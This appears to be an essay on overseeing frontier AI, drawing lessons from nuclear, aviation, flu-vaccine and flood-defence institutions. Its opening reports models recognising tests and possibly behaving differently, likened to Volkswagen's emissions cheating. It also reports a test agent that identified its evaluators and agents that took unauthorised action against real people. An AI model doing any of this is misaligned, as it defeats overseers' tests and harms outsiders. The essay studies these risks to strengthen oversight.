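A model can learn to spot an artificial task, much as airport screeners can learn to spot a badly pasted image of a gun. Researchers call this ability in models evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator looked for it with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the belief changed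 the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and recognises a random 43 per cent of them. Then 10,000 tests without misbehaviour count as only 5,700, and the 3/n upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 3 to about 5 in 10,000. Evaluators could accept that. It would be much worse if the model recognised exactly the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, because then no number of clean results would show that it behaves well outside tests.

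Evaluators are trying to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates real-world use of models. But when AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment in April 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings so they can suppress its internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it behaves differently.

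Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a comparable shift for AI, from tests before release towards staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

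Companies commonly monitor AI models live by having another model read their actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

An AI drill can also cause real harm, whereas a nuclear emergency exercise releases no radiation. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

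### Rivals, experts and the missing first disaster

Naval Reactors has no competitor, and an electricity company that shuts a reactor for repairs loses revenue, but an AI company that pauses may permanently fall behind its rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of such races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In this model, safety work can raise the risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but Victorian mine owners similarly took greater risks once they had the safety lamp.

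Independent experts are scarce, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. In the time a resident inspector takes to get to know a nuclear plant, an AI company may replace its models several times. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment for any independent replication, outside audit or external attack on the main claim, and found none. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with any such check could be as high as 28 per cent.

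People who warn of a new kind of disaster have no earlier example to point to. In the 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret and to alert governments before anyone had built a bomb. He had at best limited or ambiguous success, according to a study that Hatz reviews. Once the bomb existed, governments seriously discussed handing nuclear materials to an international body, though the main proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed.

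The first disaster might also be too large to learn from. Airlines became safer partly by studying crashes, which they could do because each crash destroyed only one aircraft. Navaie points out that nobody can ethically test an AI system until it fails if the failure could harm a whole civilisation. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but such a number isn't meaningful for AI systems, which lack the accident statistics and stable behaviour it depends on. Navaie would borrow only the underlying principle that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse and harder to reverse.

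### Institutions built for moving hazards

Some institutions keep watch over hazards that change. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so the World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients, and specialist centres sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain still recognise them. The WHO's experts also advise when to drop a strain, as they did in 2023 for one lineage of influenza B, because nobody had confirmed a natural case since March 2020.

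Manufacturers need about six months to make the influenza vaccine, and the virus can change in the meantime. After the selectors chose the strains in February 2014, a different H3N2 variant spread, and the following winter's vaccine cut Americans' risk of needing a doctor for influenza by only about 19 per cent. Researchers measure the vaccine's effectiveness every season, so the selectors soon learn how well they did. They have never had to stay alert through a quiet period, so they are a better precedent for keeping up with change than for resisting complacency.

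Aviation regulators have supervised a succession of new technologies, from jet engines to computerised controls and carbon-fibre bodies. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. When a manufacturer proposes a feature that the rules do not cover, the American regulator, the FAA, writes special conditions for it, as it did for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000. The FAA had recognised that the batteries were new, but its special conditions did not prevent the failures, and it then grounded the aircraft.

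A review triggered by a change also depends on the reviewer hearing about it. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing let a piece of flight-control software move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. Key FAA staff did not understand how powerful the software had become. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Flood planners deal with a hazard that changes more slowly. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which Britain's Environment Agency published in 2012, tracks sea level and other indicators and has a full review every ten years. To work out when to start building a new defence, the planners estimate when the water will exceed what the existing one can handle, then subtract the years needed for construction. After the first full review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from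 2065 to 2050.

The same reasoning gives a rule for AI. Suppose a safeguard becomes necessary when models can handle tasks of length H, that it takes L months to prepare, and that task length doubles every d months. Work has to start when models reach

H × 2^(−L/d).

If a safeguard takes a year to put in place and the doubling time is 4.7 months, work has to start when the ability reaches 17 per cent of H, the level at which it becomes dangerous. If the doubling time is 8 months, work has to start at 35 per cent. A government that waits until the dangerous ability appears will have its safeguard a year late.

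The people who run these systems measure the hazard instead of counting quiet years. They review the standard on fixed dates or when something important changes, and they can alter it without waiting for a disaster. However, measuring the sea does not change how it behaves, and the same may not be true of a technology.

### Arguments over the nuclear and high-reliability comparisons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon is a specific military device. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would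 not work for AI. The comparison also provides terms for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

That defence is reasonable, but it would justify almost any comparison, because almost any comparison can teach something by failing. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the sample probably comes from people who found the comparison useful. Much of the literature concerns weapons and treaties, but civilian nuclear regulation is a closer match for an AI inspectorate than the arms race is, because nuclear regulators also inspect private companies that want to run a hazardous technology.

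In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that people and AI systems doing dangerous work together must form a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should use AI where this is impossible. In 15 deployments of face recognition, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people but also had 2,451 false alarms. An officer facing an armed suspect cannot check an alarm as carefully as staff at a public event can. Dietterich also wanted these teams to adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, including their preoccupation with failure. This attitude suits a changing technology, but an organisation alarmed by both failure and its absence needs other evidence to decide when a system is safe enough to use.

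The strongest reason for doubt comes from Dulac and colleagues, who point out that the organisations in the original studies knew their technology well and had stable processes. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75. Frontier AI developers have neither advantage. Dulac and colleagues also suspect that combat weakens a crew's reliability, and cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But according to a book that Dietterich cites, the Navy responded by adopting high-reliability practices on cruisers with the same automated defence system. The critics are probably right that these practices do not make an unfamiliar technology safe, but that is not a reason to reject them.

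### Which designs transfer?

Chronic unease would survive a changing technology because it doesn't depend on the accident record, and it becomes more valuable as that record becomes less informative. Regular letters to top leaders, written dissent and self-criticism before an audit would work in an AI company whatever model it was training. Technical rules as detailed as the Navy's would not, because they would soon be out of date.

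Reporting duties need little change to keep up with the technology, because each report describes what a system has just done. Legislators should define a reportable event by how close it came to serious harm rather than by a list of known failures, because the next model may fail in a new way. California's definition is too narrow to meet this standard.

An investigation board would also work for AI if it published quickly. Major accident investigations often take more than a year, and the developer may have retired the model by then. The Chemical Safety Board released its main early findings on the Longview tank in about three months, and an AI board could do the same while it continued its inquiry.

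Protected budgets would carry over to AI oversight if the money can grow, since each generation of models requires harder tests. A fee tied to what developers spend on training would rise as the industry grows, and it would be easy to collect because only a few companies train frontier models. Legislators would still have to stop those companies from influencing how the overseer spends the fee.

Resident inspectors would also work at AI companies if they had a legal right of access and enough time for research to keep their skills current. A permanent presence matters more at an AI company than at a reactor, because an inspector who visits once a year could miss a model's whole development. Moving inspectors between companies would let them compare practices, but Japan's experience before Fukushima is a warning against moving them before they understand what they are inspecting.

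Periodic re-licensing could work for AI if any large change in a model's abilities, its training or the access people give it led to a new review, but it would not work on a ten-year or even a yearly schedule. Reviewers would have to add up small changes, or a company could avoid review by releasing many modest upgrades. They would also need to see the changes for themselves, as the 737 MAX shows. A review at least every few months would catch any changes that should have led to one but didn't.

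Compulsory exercises for staff would stay useful as models change, because staff will need to know how to cut off a model, preserve evidence and warn the government whichever model escapes control. Drills that test the model's own behaviour would stay useful only if evaluators can show that recognising the test did not change how the model behaved.

Warning units would work for AI if they kept rewriting their lists of indicators. Grabo's analysts could learn over decades what was normal for an army, but each new model changes what is normal for AI. AISI's surprise over Zero Energy shows that specialists can badly misjudge timing, so leaders should ask them for a range of dates and prepare for the earliest.

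Ordinary insurance is unsuited to catastrophic AI risk. It already works poorly for rare and very large losses, and premiums that fall after years without incidents are even less suitable when the hazard is growing. The nuclear industry's shared charge looks more promising because companies divide the cost of a loss after it happens, so nobody has to predict it. But companies would have to let rivals inspect them, and competing AI developers have strong reasons to refuse.

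AI developers have no AI disaster to commemorate, but they could teach staff about a disaster in another field, as Naval Reactors did with *Challenger*, or about smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Trainers would have to vary the details, or staff might prepare only for a repeat of the same attack, as the people of Taro prepared for a repeat of the 1933 tsunami.
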